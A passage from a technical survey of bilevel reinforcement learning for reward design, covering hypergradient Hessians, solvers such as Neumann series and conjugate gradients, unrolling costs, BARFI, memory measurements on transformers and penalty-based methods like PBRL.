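The score products exactly cancel the short Hessian, so the true curvature comes entirely from the remaining part. Using −0.112 in the formula would give a response of 0.94 instead of 2, and a hypergradient of 0.038 instead of 0.080.

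The short Hessian also depends on the absolute level of the reward. Subtracting 2 from the rewards of both actions changes neither the optimal policy nor the full Hessian. But both total rewards become −0.937, the short Hessian becomes +0.098, and the resulting hypergradient is −0.043, so the designer would raise φ when it should be lowered. A constant reward has no effect in the full formula because the average of ∇²X_t + ∇X_t ∇X_tᵀ is zero for every policy. The short Hessian's dependence on reward level is a particular concern for preference learning, where that level is arbitrary.

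*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the result in the table. The paper infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, with an entropy-regularised policy at the lower level. If training reaches the exact optimum and the policy class is flexible enough to represent it, the Hessian of J is −τF, where F is the policy's Fisher information matrix. (The paper minimises −J, so its version has a plus sign.) The Fisher matrix is the discounted average of the product of each action's score function with itself. In the example, F = p(1 − p) = 0.105, so −τF is the same −0.0525 as before. The correct Hessian at an entropy-regularised optimum therefore consists of score products, which the short Hessian omits.

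In a problem with a single state and a positive total reward, the short Hessian is the correct matrix multiplied by a positive number, so the shift term has the right direction but the wrong size. With several possible starting states, the multiplier differs between them because it depends on how much reward the optimal policy gets from each, and the direction can also be wrong. An error in size alone still matters when the fit term is present, because the learned reward is the point where the two terms balance. In the earlier comparison example, where people preferred A 90% of the time, the correct hypergradient is zero at φ = 1.1, while the one computed with the short Hessian is zero at about 1.3. The second value is closer to the true reward of 2.2 only because the error weakens a term that moves the learned reward away from it.

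Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, also deliberately dropped parts of a policy's Hessian. They wanted to use second-derivative information to speed up ordinary policy training. They analysed the Hessian term by term and discarded the terms that become negligible near a local optimum. One of their two methods also drops a term that could stop the Hessian from being negative definite, which guarantees an uphill step.

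Furmston and Lever's use of the matrix tolerates more error than a hypergradient does. They multiply the policy gradient by an inverse matrix, so the step is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and an inaccurate matrix changes the path to the optimum but not the optimum itself. In a hypergradient, the inverse Hessian is part of the gradient being computed, so an error in it can change where the optimisation converges. Chakraborty and colleagues do not present their expression as an approximation, and they use it again in the appendix to bound the size and smoothness of the Hessian for their convergence proof.

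### Exact derivatives in the analysis

The convergence analysis also assumes the algorithm has oracle access to these derivatives, meaning it receives the exact expectations. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that only sampled estimates are available in practice, because the environment's transition probabilities are unknown. They set this problem aside to focus on the link between policy and reward, and suggest that standard techniques from stochastic optimisation could extend the proof.

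Sampling noise in the Hessian biases the estimate of dθ*/dφ because the formula inverts the Hessian. Suppose the Hessian estimate in the example is −0.0225 half the time and −0.0825 the other half, so that it is correct on average. The resulting estimates of dθ*/dφ are 4.67 and 1.27, which average about 3 instead of 2. Averaging many of these estimates would not remove the error. The trainer would have to average the Hessian estimates before inverting them, or control the error in some other way.

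Furmston and Lever note that sampled Hessians have a higher variance than sampled gradients, which are themselves often too noisy. Estimation is even harder when the policy is nearly deterministic. At τ = 0.1 and φ = 1, the policy in the example takes action B about once in 22,000 tries. The Hessian and the mixed derivative are then both close to zero, and the response is the ratio between them. A batch of a thousand samples would usually contain no B and give almost no information about either derivative.

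### The 2023 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots in work published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their main comparison covers three tasks. In Walker, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged figure must move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, from the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm must open a door or press a button whose position varies.

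Simulated teachers supplied the comparisons. A perfectly rational teacher always prefers the trajectory with the higher true return. To make the teachers more like people, the researchers added random choices, occasional mistakes and a tendency to give more weight to the later steps of a trajectory.

The two alternating baselines, PEBBLE and SURF, were strong methods at the time. PEBBLE starts with unsupervised pre-training and relabels its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds data augmentation and labels that the reward model assigns to unlabelled pairs. An "oracle" policy trained directly on the true reward was the reference. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL approached the oracle's return sooner than either baseline and needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task.

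The researchers also looked at the behaviour itself, in case the policy scored well on the fitted reward without doing the task. After 500,000 environment steps, the A-PARL policy opened the door and the PEBBLE policy got stuck. The comparison with SURF is less secure, because Chakraborty and colleagues limited the augmentation and the extra labels for fairness, and they say that using much more of both could improve SURF's results.

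It is unclear how much the Hessian contributed to these results. The networks for the Control Suite had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, so two adjacent hidden layers have over a million weights between them. A full Hessian would have more than 10¹² entries, too many to form and invert directly. In the appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues say they computed meta-gradients with standard software libraries, naming TorchOpt and BOML, and used "first-order approximate algorithms" to make the computation more tractable. They do not say which derivatives these algorithms replaced, or which of the reported results depended on them.

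The training method also differed from the one in the analysis. The appendix lists settings for soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that includes an entropy bonus and learns to estimate action values, whereas the published algorithm takes plain policy-gradient steps on a return without the bonus. The bonus makes a well-behaved optimum more plausible, but because of it the theorem and the learning curves concern different lower-level problems.

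The paper has no ablation, which could have settled the matter by dropping the shift term in one run, using the short Hessian in another, and using the version with score products in a third. PEBBLE comes closest to a run without the shift term, since it shared A-PARL's hyperparameters, but this comparison cannot show whether second derivatives were responsible for the gain or whether a cruder estimate of the policy's response would have done as well. Later work has tried to avoid second derivatives. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) call Hessian-based hypergradient methods unscalable and derive their own algorithm from the softmax form of the optimal policy instead.

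## Approximating second-order derivatives and what they cost

A language model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 98 million terabytes, while the model takes up 14 gigabytes. But the Hessian enters the hypergradient formula only through the solution of one linear system. Some solvers use the matrix only to multiply it by vectors, which a computer can do without forming the matrix.

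### Hessian-vector products

The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves in the direction v. We can approximate it by computing the gradient at θ and at θ + εv for some small ε, subtracting the first from the second, and dividing by ε. In the two-action example with φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the policy gradient is 0 at θ = 2 and −0.000521 at θ = 2.01. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives −0.0521, close to the true curvature of −0.0525. The method needs two gradients however many parameters there are, but rounding errors make the result inaccurate if ε is very small.

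An exact method uses the identity

∇²J · v = ∇(∇J · v), with v held constant.

The inner product ∇J · v is a single number, the slope of J in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule to every operation in a program, can differentiate this number with respect to θ to give the product of the Hessian and v. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) credits the fast version of this technique to Pearlmutter in 1994. Differentiating the same number with respect to φ gives the product of the transposed mixed derivative and v, so computing the hypergradient requires neither matrix in full.

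Estimates of the compute needed for one Hessian-vector product vary by a small factor. Rajeswaran and colleagues assume that it typically takes up to five times as long as a gradient and at most twice the memory. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts nine large matrix multiplications per linear layer of a transformer, against three for a gradient, and puts the ratio at about three. *OFMU* (2025), which uses the products to make language models forget selected training data, counts one additional backward pass and calls the overhead negligible. All three figures come from counting operations, not from timing a large model, and a solver may need many such products.

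### The Neumann series and conjugate gradients

Let C = −∇²_θθ J, so that curvature is positive at a maximum of J. Solving C u = ∇_θ f for u gives the indirect part of the hypergradient, (∇²_θφ J)ᵀ u. In the two-action example, C = 0.0525 and ∇_θ f = 0.040, so u = 0.76.

The Neumann series replaces division by C with repeated multiplication. For a single number c it is the geometric series

1/c = η[1 + (1 − ηc) + (1 − ηc)² + …],

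where η is a step size chosen so that ηc lies between 0 and 2. The same formula holds for matrices, and the algorithm is short:

1. Set v and p equal to ∇_θ f.
2. Replace v with v − ηCv, and add the new v to p.
3. Repeat step 2 until p contains the chosen number of terms, then return ηp as the estimate of u.

Each repetition requires one Hessian-vector product. After n terms, the relative error for curvature c is (1 − ηc)ⁿ, where η is the step size. With c = 0.0525 and η = 1, the error is 58% after 10 terms and 7% after 50. Stopping at 10 terms would give a hypergradient of 0.033 instead of 0.080. A step size of 19 would give the answer in one term here, but a policy with many parameters usually has much steeper directions too, and the series diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the steepest curvature.

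The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If η is 1 divided by the largest curvature, each additional term multiplies the error in the direction of smallest curvature by 1 − 1/κ, so the number of terms needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ.

Conjugate gradients is a solver that chooses its own step sizes:

1. Start with u = 0, and set both the residual r and the search direction d equal to ∇_θ f.
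2. Compute q = Cd, which takes one Hessian-vector product, and the step length a = (r · r)/(d · q).
3. Add ad to u and subtract aq from r.
4. Divide the new r · r by the old one, multiply d by the result, and add the new r to get the next direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until r is small.

Step 4 makes each new direction "conjugate" to the earlier ones, meaning that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most as many steps as there are distinct curvatures. Its worst-case step count grows with √κ rather than κ, which greatly reduces the number of steps when κ is large.

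| Condition number κ | Neumann terms for 1% error | Conjugate-gradient steps for 1% error (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 9 |
| 100 | 459 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 | 84 |
| 10,000 | about 46,000 | 265 |

Large condition numbers arise easily in policies. Suppose a policy faces two equally common states, with one logit for each. In one state the two actions are equally good, and in the other one action is better by 10τ. At an entropy-regularised optimum, the curvature in each direction is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either action. This is 0.25 for the first state and about 0.000045 for the second. The condition number is therefore about 5,500, and lowering τ further would make it grow exponentially. Conjugate gradients would still finish in two steps, because there are only two curvatures, but the Neumann series would need about 25,000 terms.

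Rajeswaran and colleagues proved the √κ rate for their method when the lower level is strongly convex. They tested it on a regression problem built to have a large condition number. Two conjugate-gradient steps left a small permanent error in the hypergradient, and five removed it. They also used five steps for image-recognition networks, where they had no exact hypergradient to compare against.

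Stopping a solver early can keep nearly flat directions from dominating the answer. An exact solve divides by the curvature, so it can greatly amplify those directions, along with any noise in them. A Neumann sum with n terms and step size η multiplies each direction by at most nη. This limits the amplification, but it also shrinks the real response in those directions.

### Unrolling the training steps

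Implicit differentiation assumes that training has reached the optimum. Unrolling avoids this assumption by treating the training run itself as a formula and differentiating it. One gradient step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇_θ J(φ, θₖ),

and differentiating both sides with respect to φ gives

dθₖ₊₁/dφ = (I − ηC) dθₖ/dφ + η ∇²_θφ J,

where I is the identity matrix and the second derivatives are those at θₖ. If the starting policy does not depend on φ, then dθ₀/dφ = 0.

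Near the optimum, the second derivatives barely change from step to step, so K steps of this recursion add up to the first K terms of the Neumann series, and unrolling has the same truncation error. In the two-action example with η = 1, unrolling ten steps from θ = 2 gives a response of 0.83 instead of 2, and unrolling one step gives 0.105. These values are correct for a policy trained for ten steps or one, but biased when the designer uses them in place of the response to full training. In a policy with many parameters, the error affects the direction of the hypergradient as well as its size, because within a few steps the policy responds almost completely along steep directions but hardly at all along flat ones.

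A single step is still attractive because it needs no Hessian. The response is η∇²_θφ J, and the indirect part of the hypergradient is η(∇²_θφ J)ᵀ∇_θ f. A descent step on φ then raises the reward of an action if making that action more likely would lower f. This is a sensible local rule, but it doesn't account for how far the policy would eventually move.

Differentiating through more training steps requires either a lot of computation or a lot of memory. Forward mode carries dθₖ/dφ through training and needs no record of earlier steps. But this matrix has a column for every reward parameter, so the method suits rewards with only a handful of parameters. Reverse mode runs the training first and then works backwards from ∇_θ f. It handles millions of reward parameters at once, but it needs the policy's state at each training step.

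Rajeswaran and colleagues found that unrolling the training of a four-layer image network filled the memory of a 12-gigabyte graphics processor after about 16 steps.

Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by saving only the parameters and the optimiser's state at each step, and recomputing the network's intermediate results (its activations) when they are needed. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, needs 84 gigabytes per saved step at four bytes per number, or 840 gigabytes for ten steps.

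### Meta-gradients for rewards

A meta-gradient is a derivative that passes through a learner's own updates. In reward shaping, it lets the learner adjust its training reward according to how its next updates affect the true return. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops a version where the agent designs its own shaping reward during training, without an expert. This version combines the learned reward with an exploration bonus to address a weakness of meta-gradients under sparse rewards. If no trajectory has yet earned a reward, the estimated gradient of the true return is zero, and so is the meta-gradient. Devidze's test environments include variants with "distractor" states.

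Meta-Reward-Net, which Runze Liu and colleagues presented in 2022, applies two-level learning to preferences. The lower level uses the current reward to train a policy and a Q-function, a learned estimate of action values. The upper level measures how well the Q-function predicts people's comparisons, and differentiates that loss through the Q-function's update to the reward parameters. In PARL, by contrast, the policy affects the loss by determining which trajectories people compare. Meta-Reward-Net can use a fixed dataset of comparisons, but its upper level still depends on the lower one because the loss is computed from the Q-function trained on the reward rather than from the reward itself.

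*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) trains a reward model for use on unseen tasks. Each round draws a task at random, trains a policy on the current reward for a fixed number of steps, and then updates the reward. After the last round, the reward stays fixed and a new policy trains on it to convergence for a new task. Truncation bias matters here because policies train for fewer steps during reward learning than when the reward is later used.

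### BARFI

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, applied implicit differentiation to reward shaping. Their method, BARFI, starts from a true reward r_p and a designer's heuristic r_aux, which may be helpful or misleading. It learns how to blend them:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a).

The weights depend on the state, so the learner can use the heuristic in some states and cancel it in others. The upper level maximises the true return. Many blends lead to equally good policies, including one that leaves out the heuristic, so Gupta and colleagues add a way to choose among them. BARFI also learns the discount factor used in training, and the upper objective penalises large values of it. This favours rewards that promptly indicate which action is good, since later rewards have little effect on a policy trained with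 a small discount factor.

For CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, BARFI begins with 150 episodes on the plain sum r_p + r_aux. In each later round, it collects three new episodes to estimate the policy gradient of the true return and uses stored episodes to estimate the curvature and the mixed derivative. It then updates the reward once and makes 15 further policy updates, starting from the previous policy.

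BARFI's Hessian has the same form as the short Hessian in A-PARL, which omits the products of score functions. This form is correct for BARFI because the lower level trains on stored episodes without reweighting them to match the current policy, so the data distribution does not depend on θ within each round. However, the resulting policy is not the best response to r_φ in the environment, because old episodes under-represent what the new policy would do. Gupta and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible r_φ can compensate for this mismatch, since the upper level evaluates the policy by its true return.

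The Neumann approximation is much cruder. The experiments used five Hessian-vector products per reward update, with η = 0.0005 for three of the four environments and 0.001 for the fourth. At η = 0.0005 and a curvature of 0.0525, the method would multiply ∇_θ f by 0.003, whereas an exact solve would multiply it by 19. Unless the curvature reaches the hundreds, every direction gets nearly the same multiplier, and the update is close to the one-step rule described above. The curvature may have been that large in CartPole, where returns are large and the Hessian scales with them. The printed pseudocode also subtracts the Hessian-vector product, but a maximised objective requires adding it. This error would give steep directions more weight instead of less, though with so few terms and such a small step, it matters only when the curvature is large.

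The heuristics for CartPole came from a hand-tuned controller that solves the task. The good one gave a reward of 5 for each action that matched the controller's and −1 for any other, and the misleading one reversed the signs. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the top. The good heuristic rewarded the car for pushing in its direction of motion, and the partly helpful one rewarded speed.

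The comparison methods were the plain sum and potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ. Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal if Φ depends only on states. Gupta and colleagues extended it to heuristics that also depend on actions, so this guarantee no longer holds.

| True return | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
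| CartPole, good heuristic | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, misleading heuristic | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500 |
| MountainCar, good heuristic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, partly helpful heuristic | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in every row. The potential-based scores in CartPole look strange because the shaping terms cancel in pairs when summed over an episode, leaving roughly −r_aux for the current action. The learner therefore receives the heuristic with its sign reversed, which severely hurts learning when the heuristic is good and helps it greatly when the heuristic is bad.

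The table doesn't include a learner that ignores the heuristic. Such a learner might well have matched BARFI in CartPole, because the true reward arrives at every step. The case for learning a blend is stronger in MountainCar, where the true reward is sparse.

In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, Gupta and colleagues added a bonus of 50 for entering the central square. A policy trained on the plain sum of the two circled the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for that square, and its policy went to the goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the heuristic penalised the force applied at the joints. All methods learned with the standard penalty, but only BARFI and an unrolled version of it made progress when the penalty was four times as large.

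The HalfCheetah experiment was meant to show that the method scales, but the policy network had one hidden layer of 32 units and the learned reward had only two parameters, a constant and a weight on the penalty. All the experiments together took 15 to 16 years of single-thread processor time. They show that a learned blend can withstand a bad heuristic on small tasks, but give little indication of how an implicit method behaves with billions of parameters. Gupta and colleagues do not recommend the unrolled version, because its time and memory grew with the number of policy updates.

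### Measured costs on transformers

The best measurements of the resources that second-order derivatives need on modern networks come from unrolling. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ordering the computation on H100 graphics processors and Google's TPU v5p chips. Standard code runs reverse mode twice, and the second run needs the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. Forward mode carries derivatives along with the computation and doesn't store these results. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying it by a vector from the left or the right gives the same numbers, so the program can replace the second reverse-mode run with forward mode and still compute the same exact derivative.

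Kemaev and colleagues tested language models of 57 to 306 million parameters with two, four or eight training steps per outer update. The tasks were learning step sizes, starting parameters and weights for individual training examples. They did not test reward learning, although learning example weights is similar in structure. In 80% of the configurations, the new ordering cut working memory by about 75%. The median reduction in time was 12%, and the largest was 25%.

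The absolute amounts for two individual models cover one outer update on a GPU. Both versions recompute activations within each layer to save memory, and the mixed version also stores the gradient from each training step.

| Model | Version | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | Standard | 54.2 GB | 1.33 s |
| 44 million parameters | Mixed-mode | 16.4 GB | 1.19 s |
| 489 million parameters | Standard | 180.1 GB | does not fit |
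| 489 million parameters | Mixed-mode | 54.8 GB | 5.45 s |

The processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, so changing the ordering let the larger model fit on one device. The time saved depends on the baseline. On the TPU, the standard version of the smaller model without recomputation took 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.94 seconds for the memory-saving mixed version, but it used over five times as much memory.

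Kemaev and colleagues report 10 to 25 times less working memory for models of up to 16 billion parameters. Total memory falls by a factor of only four to six, because saved parameters and optimiser states still take up space. Above 1 billion parameters, the standard version would need more than ten times the memory of any available device, so nobody could have run it for comparison. The horizons are also short. With η = 1 and the curvature of the two-action example, eight steps capture only 35% of the full response.

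An implicit solver avoids storing the training path but must compute Hessian-vector products at every reward update. Ten conjugate-gradient steps, at three gradients per product, take about as much computation as 30 policy gradients. If the policy takes 15 steps between reward updates, as in BARFI, the solver triples the total computation. If the policy takes 1,000 steps, the solver adds 3%. Whether this overhead is "negligible", as *OFMU* describes it, therefore depends on the training schedule.

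### Fused attention kernels

Another obstacle is the memory used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token (a word or word fragment) to the others. A plain implementation builds a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that is 67 million entries per attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 137 gigabytes to store all the tables at two bytes per entry.

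*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that computes attention block by block without storing the full table of attention scores. Its backward pass was derived by hand. Automatic differentiation software can call this backward pass to get a gradient, but it cannot compute second derivatives through the kernel unless someone also supplies code for them.

*Nexus* (2026) calls exact second-order products prohibitive in practical language-model pretraining, even though in theory they add only a constant factor of overhead. Optimised attention kernels typically lack efficient support for second derivatives, and falling back on ordinary attention greatly increases memory use. Extra memory per device is also hard to accommodate in large distributed runs. This engineering judgement is compatible with the low operation counts in *OFMU*, which do not account for the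 kernels.

*FlashBoB* (2026) supplies the missing second-order derivative for softmax attention. A user needs to replace only the attention call in a model for the usual two-step method to return an exact Hessian-vector product. This method differentiates a backward pass with another backward pass, an ordering that Kemaev and colleagues replaced to save memory. Combining the two savings would require a forward-mode derivative of the attention kernel's backward pass.

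### Noise from sampled trajectories

In supervised learning, software can differentiate the loss on a batch of text exactly. In reinforcement learning, sampling trajectories adds noise to the estimates, and more to the Hessian than to the gradient, as Furmston and Lever noted. The two-action example, with φ = 1, τ = 0.5 and one sampled action per estimate, shows how large the difference is.

| Quantity | True value | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples for 10% precision |
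|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | 0.105 | 0.039 | about 14 |
| Full Hessian of J | −0.0525 | 0.139 | about 700 |

A sample of A gives a Hessian estimate of −0.104, and a sample of B gives +0.326. Their average is correct only when A and B occur in the right proportion. In a batch of ten, the average is positive if there are three or more Bs, which happens about 11% of the time. The estimated hypergradient then has the wrong sign, and a solver that relies on positive curvature can fail.

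In this example, subtracting a suitable constant, known as a baseline, from the total reward ensures that the estimate never has the wrong sign. Both actions have the same total reward at the optimum, and subtracting it leaves −τ times the squared score function, which averages to the −τF of the earlier Fisher-matrix result. However, the estimate's standard deviation is still 0.123. More than a quarter of batches of ten contain no B, and these give an estimated response of 16.8 instead of 2.

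Longer trajectories make the problem worse. The gradient multiplies returns by a sum of score functions, while the Hessian multiplies them by the square of such a sum. If the scores at different steps are independent and the return stays the same size, gradient noise grows with the square root of the trajectory's length, and Hessian noise grows in proportion to the length. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies gradient noise by 10 and Hessian noise by 100. Bringing the noise back down would take 100 times as many trajectories for the gradient and 10,000 times as many for the Hessian.

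The choice of solver also affects how noise biases the result. Conjugate gradients requires the same matrix at every step, so the trainer must fix one batch, and inverting that noisy estimate still biases the result. The Neumann series only multiplies by the matrix, so if each multiplication uses a fresh, independent batch, the expected result is exactly the truncated series. But a 50-term series then requires 49 independent batches of trajectories for each reward update, and in the two-action example it would still fall 7% short of the exact value.

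## First-order penalty methods

An implicit-gradient method needs second derivatives to calculate how far the best response would move. A first-order penalty method instead trains a second policy that has moved slightly from the best response and compares the two. This requires only first derivatives, which avoids estimating a Hessian from trajectories.

### Charging for a suboptimal policy

The bilevel problem requires θ to maximise J(φ, θ) exactly. An equivalent requirement is that the gap between the highest achievable J and the policy's own J is zero. A penalty method drops this requirement and charges for the gap instead:

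minimise F_λ(φ, θ) = f(φ, θ) + λ[max J(φ, θ′) − J(φ, θ)] over φ and θ,

where the maximum is over θ′. Shen and colleagues trace penalties of this kind back to 1983. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, credit two groups with introducing the reformulation in 2023 as a way to avoid second derivatives.

For a fixed reward, let the penalised policy θ_λ be the policy that minimises F_λ. The maximum does not depend on θ, so θ_λ maximises J − f/λ, which is the usual objective plus a small term that favours lower f.

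Minimising f pushes the policy away from the best response θ* at any finite λ. Moving a small distance d from θ* reduces J by an amount proportional to d², because J is flat at its maximum, but it can reduce f by an amount proportional to d. For small enough d, the reduction in f therefore outweighs the penalty. Because no finite λ enforces the constraint exactly, Zeng and colleagues raise λ on a fixed schedule instead of adjusting it until the constraint holds, as an algorithm would with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

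### Replacing the Hessian with two gradients

Once θ = θ_λ, the penalised objective depends only on φ, and its gradient is

∇_φ f(φ, θ_λ) + λ[∇_φ J(φ, θ*) − ∇_φ J(φ, θ_λ)].

Every derivative here holds the policy fixed. The envelope theorem justifies this because, at an optimum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the quantity being optimised. If φ affects only the reward, ∇_φ J is the expected discounted sum of ∇_φ r_φ along the policy's trajectories. A trainer can estimate this gradient by running the policy and differentiating the reward model. A descent step then raises the reward for behaviour more common under the penalised policy than under the best response, and lowers it for behaviour less common.

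Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, show why this approximates the hypergradient. In the notation used here, the argument has three steps:

1. At θ_λ the two forces on the policy balance, so ∇_θ f = λ∇_θ J.
2. The policy gradient ∇_θ J is zero at θ*, so close to θ* it is approximately ∇²_θθ J · (θ_λ − θ*). Combining this with step 1 gives θ_λ − θ* ≈ (1/λ)[∇²_θθ J]⁻¹∇_θ f.
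3. The difference ∇_φ J(φ, θ*) − ∇_φ J(φ, θ_λ) is approximately −(∇²_θφ J)ᵀ(θ_λ − θ*). Multiplying by λ cancels the 1/λ from step 2 and leaves −(∇²_θφ J)ᵀ[∇²_θθ J]⁻¹∇_θ f.

The result is the indirect part of the hypergradient. The approximations drop terms proportional to the squared distance between the policies, which is of order 1/λ². Multiplying these terms by λ gives an error of order 1/λ. Evaluating ∇_φ f at θ_λ instead of θ* adds another error of the same order.

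In the two-action example, ∂J/∂φ is p, the probability of action A, and f does not contain φ. The penalty estimate is therefore λ(p* − p_λ), where p* and p_λ are the probabilities under the best response and the penalised policy. Setting the derivative of J − f/λ to zero gives θ_λ = [φ − (p_λ − 0.5)/λ]/τ. The results for φ = 1 and τ = 0.5 are as follows.

| λ | θ_λ | p_λ | λ(p* − p_λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
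| 10 | 1.9255 | 0.87275 | 0.0805 |
| 100 | 1.9924 | 0.88000 | 0.0800 |
| Exact hypergradient | θ* = 2 | p* = 0.88080 | 0.0800 |

With more digits, the estimates are 0.08052 at λ = 10 and 0.08003 at λ = 100, and the exact value is 0.07996. The errors are about 0.7% and 0.08%, respectively.

At λ = 100, the scaled difference between the policies, λ(θ* − θ_λ), is 0.76, the same as the solution u of the linear system C u = ∇_θ f in the discussion of solvers. Training the penalised policy therefore in effect solves the same system as the Neumann series or conjugate gradients. It also has the same difficulty with nearly flat directions, because plain gradient ascent on the policy is slow in them.

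The upper objective also stays the same. If f is the PARL objective, a more accurate penalty gradient brings the designer closer to its minimum but does not remove the objective's bias towards comparisons that are easy to predict.

### The value penalty and the Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues analyse two ways of measuring how far a policy falls short of optimal. The first is the gap in J used above, which they call the value penalty. Its derivative with respect to θ is an ordinary policy gradient with the sign reversed, but its derivative with respect to φ may not exist when there is more than one best response. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, the highest achievable return is max(0, φ), which has a kink at φ = 0. Entropy regularisation makes the best response unique and removes the kink.

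The Bellman penalty judges the policy one action at a time, using the optimal action values Q*. In each state, it compares

Σₐ π(a|s)Q*(s, a) + τH(π(·|s))

for the policy π_θ with the highest value that any action probabilities could achieve. It then averages the shortfall over the distribution of starting states, which must include every state. The penalty is what the agent would lose by choosing one action with π_θ and behaving optimally afterwards.

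With an entropy bonus, both penalties reduce to KL divergences from the softmax policy π*. The Bellman penalty is τ times the average of KL(π_θ ‖ π*) over starting states. The value penalty is τ times the discounted sum of the same divergence along trajectories that π_θ generates. The trajectories include the starting states, so the value penalty is never smaller than the Bellman penalty. The difference is large when the policy makes mistakes in states that it often reaches but where episodes rarely start.

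The Bellman penalty has the advantage of being strongly convex in the action probabilities, because Q* is fixed for a given reward. The value penalty lacks this guarantee because changing the probabilities also changes which states the policy visits.

### How large λ must be

Suppose the designer will accept a gap of at most δ. For the value penalty, Shen and colleagues show that λ ≥ C/δ is enough, where C is twice the largest absolute value of f. A best response has zero penalty and f at most C/2, so the minimum of F_λ is at most C/2. Since f is never below −C/2, the penalty at the minimum is at most C, and the gap is at most C/λ.

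For the Bellman penalty, λ ≥ L/√(τδ) is enough, where L is the maximum rate at which f changes with the action probabilities. Making δ 100 times smaller therefore requires a λ 100 times larger with the value penalty but only ten times larger with the Bellman penalty.

These values of λ are sufficient, but they can be far larger than necessary. In the two-action example, λ = 10 gives a gap of 0.00015. To guarantee that gap, the value-penalty bound requires a λ of about 1,700, and the Bellman bound requires about 41. The two penalties are the same function in this example because it has only one state and one choice. The bounds differ because the proof for the value penalty uses only the range of f, while the proof for the Bellman penalty also uses the penalty's curvature.

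Shen and colleagues used much smaller values of λ in their experiments on ten random Stackelberg games with 100 states and five actions per player, setting it to 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty. The follower's gap still approached zero, and with either penalty the leader earned more than when each player followed its own gradient. The value penalty gave the leader the highest return, despite its weaker bound.

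### Shen and colleagues' algorithm

Their algorithm, PBRL, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward until it is close to optimal, and use it in place of θ*.
2. Estimate the gradient of the penalty by comparing this policy with the current θ.
3. Add λ times that gradient to the gradient of f, and take one descent step on φ and θ together.

The algorithm runs an inner loop to compute the best response, but updates the penalised policy with only one step per iteration. A large λ slows the algorithm because the convergence theorem limits the step size to 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p bound how quickly the gradients of f and of the penalty change.

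Shen and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) tested PBRL on learning from comparisons in three Atari games (Seaquest, BeamRider and MsPacman). The baseline was DRLHF, the alternating method of Christiano and colleagues. Both methods trained policies with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that also learns a value function. To estimate the best achievable performance, they also trained an A2C learner with the true game score as its reward.

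The experiment compared segments of 25 time steps and always labelled the one with the higher true score as preferred. The reward model was warmed up with 500 passes over 576 labelled pairs. After that, it trained for one pass every few hundred policy updates, with 16 new pairs each time. A buffer kept the latest 3,000 pairs.

In Seaquest, PBRL and DRLHF reached similar final scores, but DRLHF was less stable during training. In BeamRider and MsPacman, PBRL reached a higher best episode return than DRLHF and became comparable to the learner trained on the true reward. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

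Both methods used the same policy trainer, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the shift term than the A-PARL experiments did. However, the labels contained no random disagreement, so the experiment could not show the distortion that arises when people split evenly on a pair. The method also needed tuning. The policy update included the upper-level loss with a coefficient that started at 0.001 and then decayed. This coefficient acts as 1/λ, so its initial value corresponds to a λ of about 1,000 if the return has weight 1. Shen and colleagues found training "very sensitive" to the coefficient and generally chose a value at which the upper-level loss converged stably.

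### A single loop with a fading entropy bonus

PBRL still trains a policy almost to the end before each reward update. Zeng and colleagues remove this inner loop. Their algorithm keeps two policies, one chasing θ* and the other chasing θ_λ, and a table of state values for each. Every iteration takes one environment step with each policy and then updates everything at once:

- The reward parameters move along the sampled gradient of f plus λ times the difference between ∇_φ r_φ at the two sampled steps.
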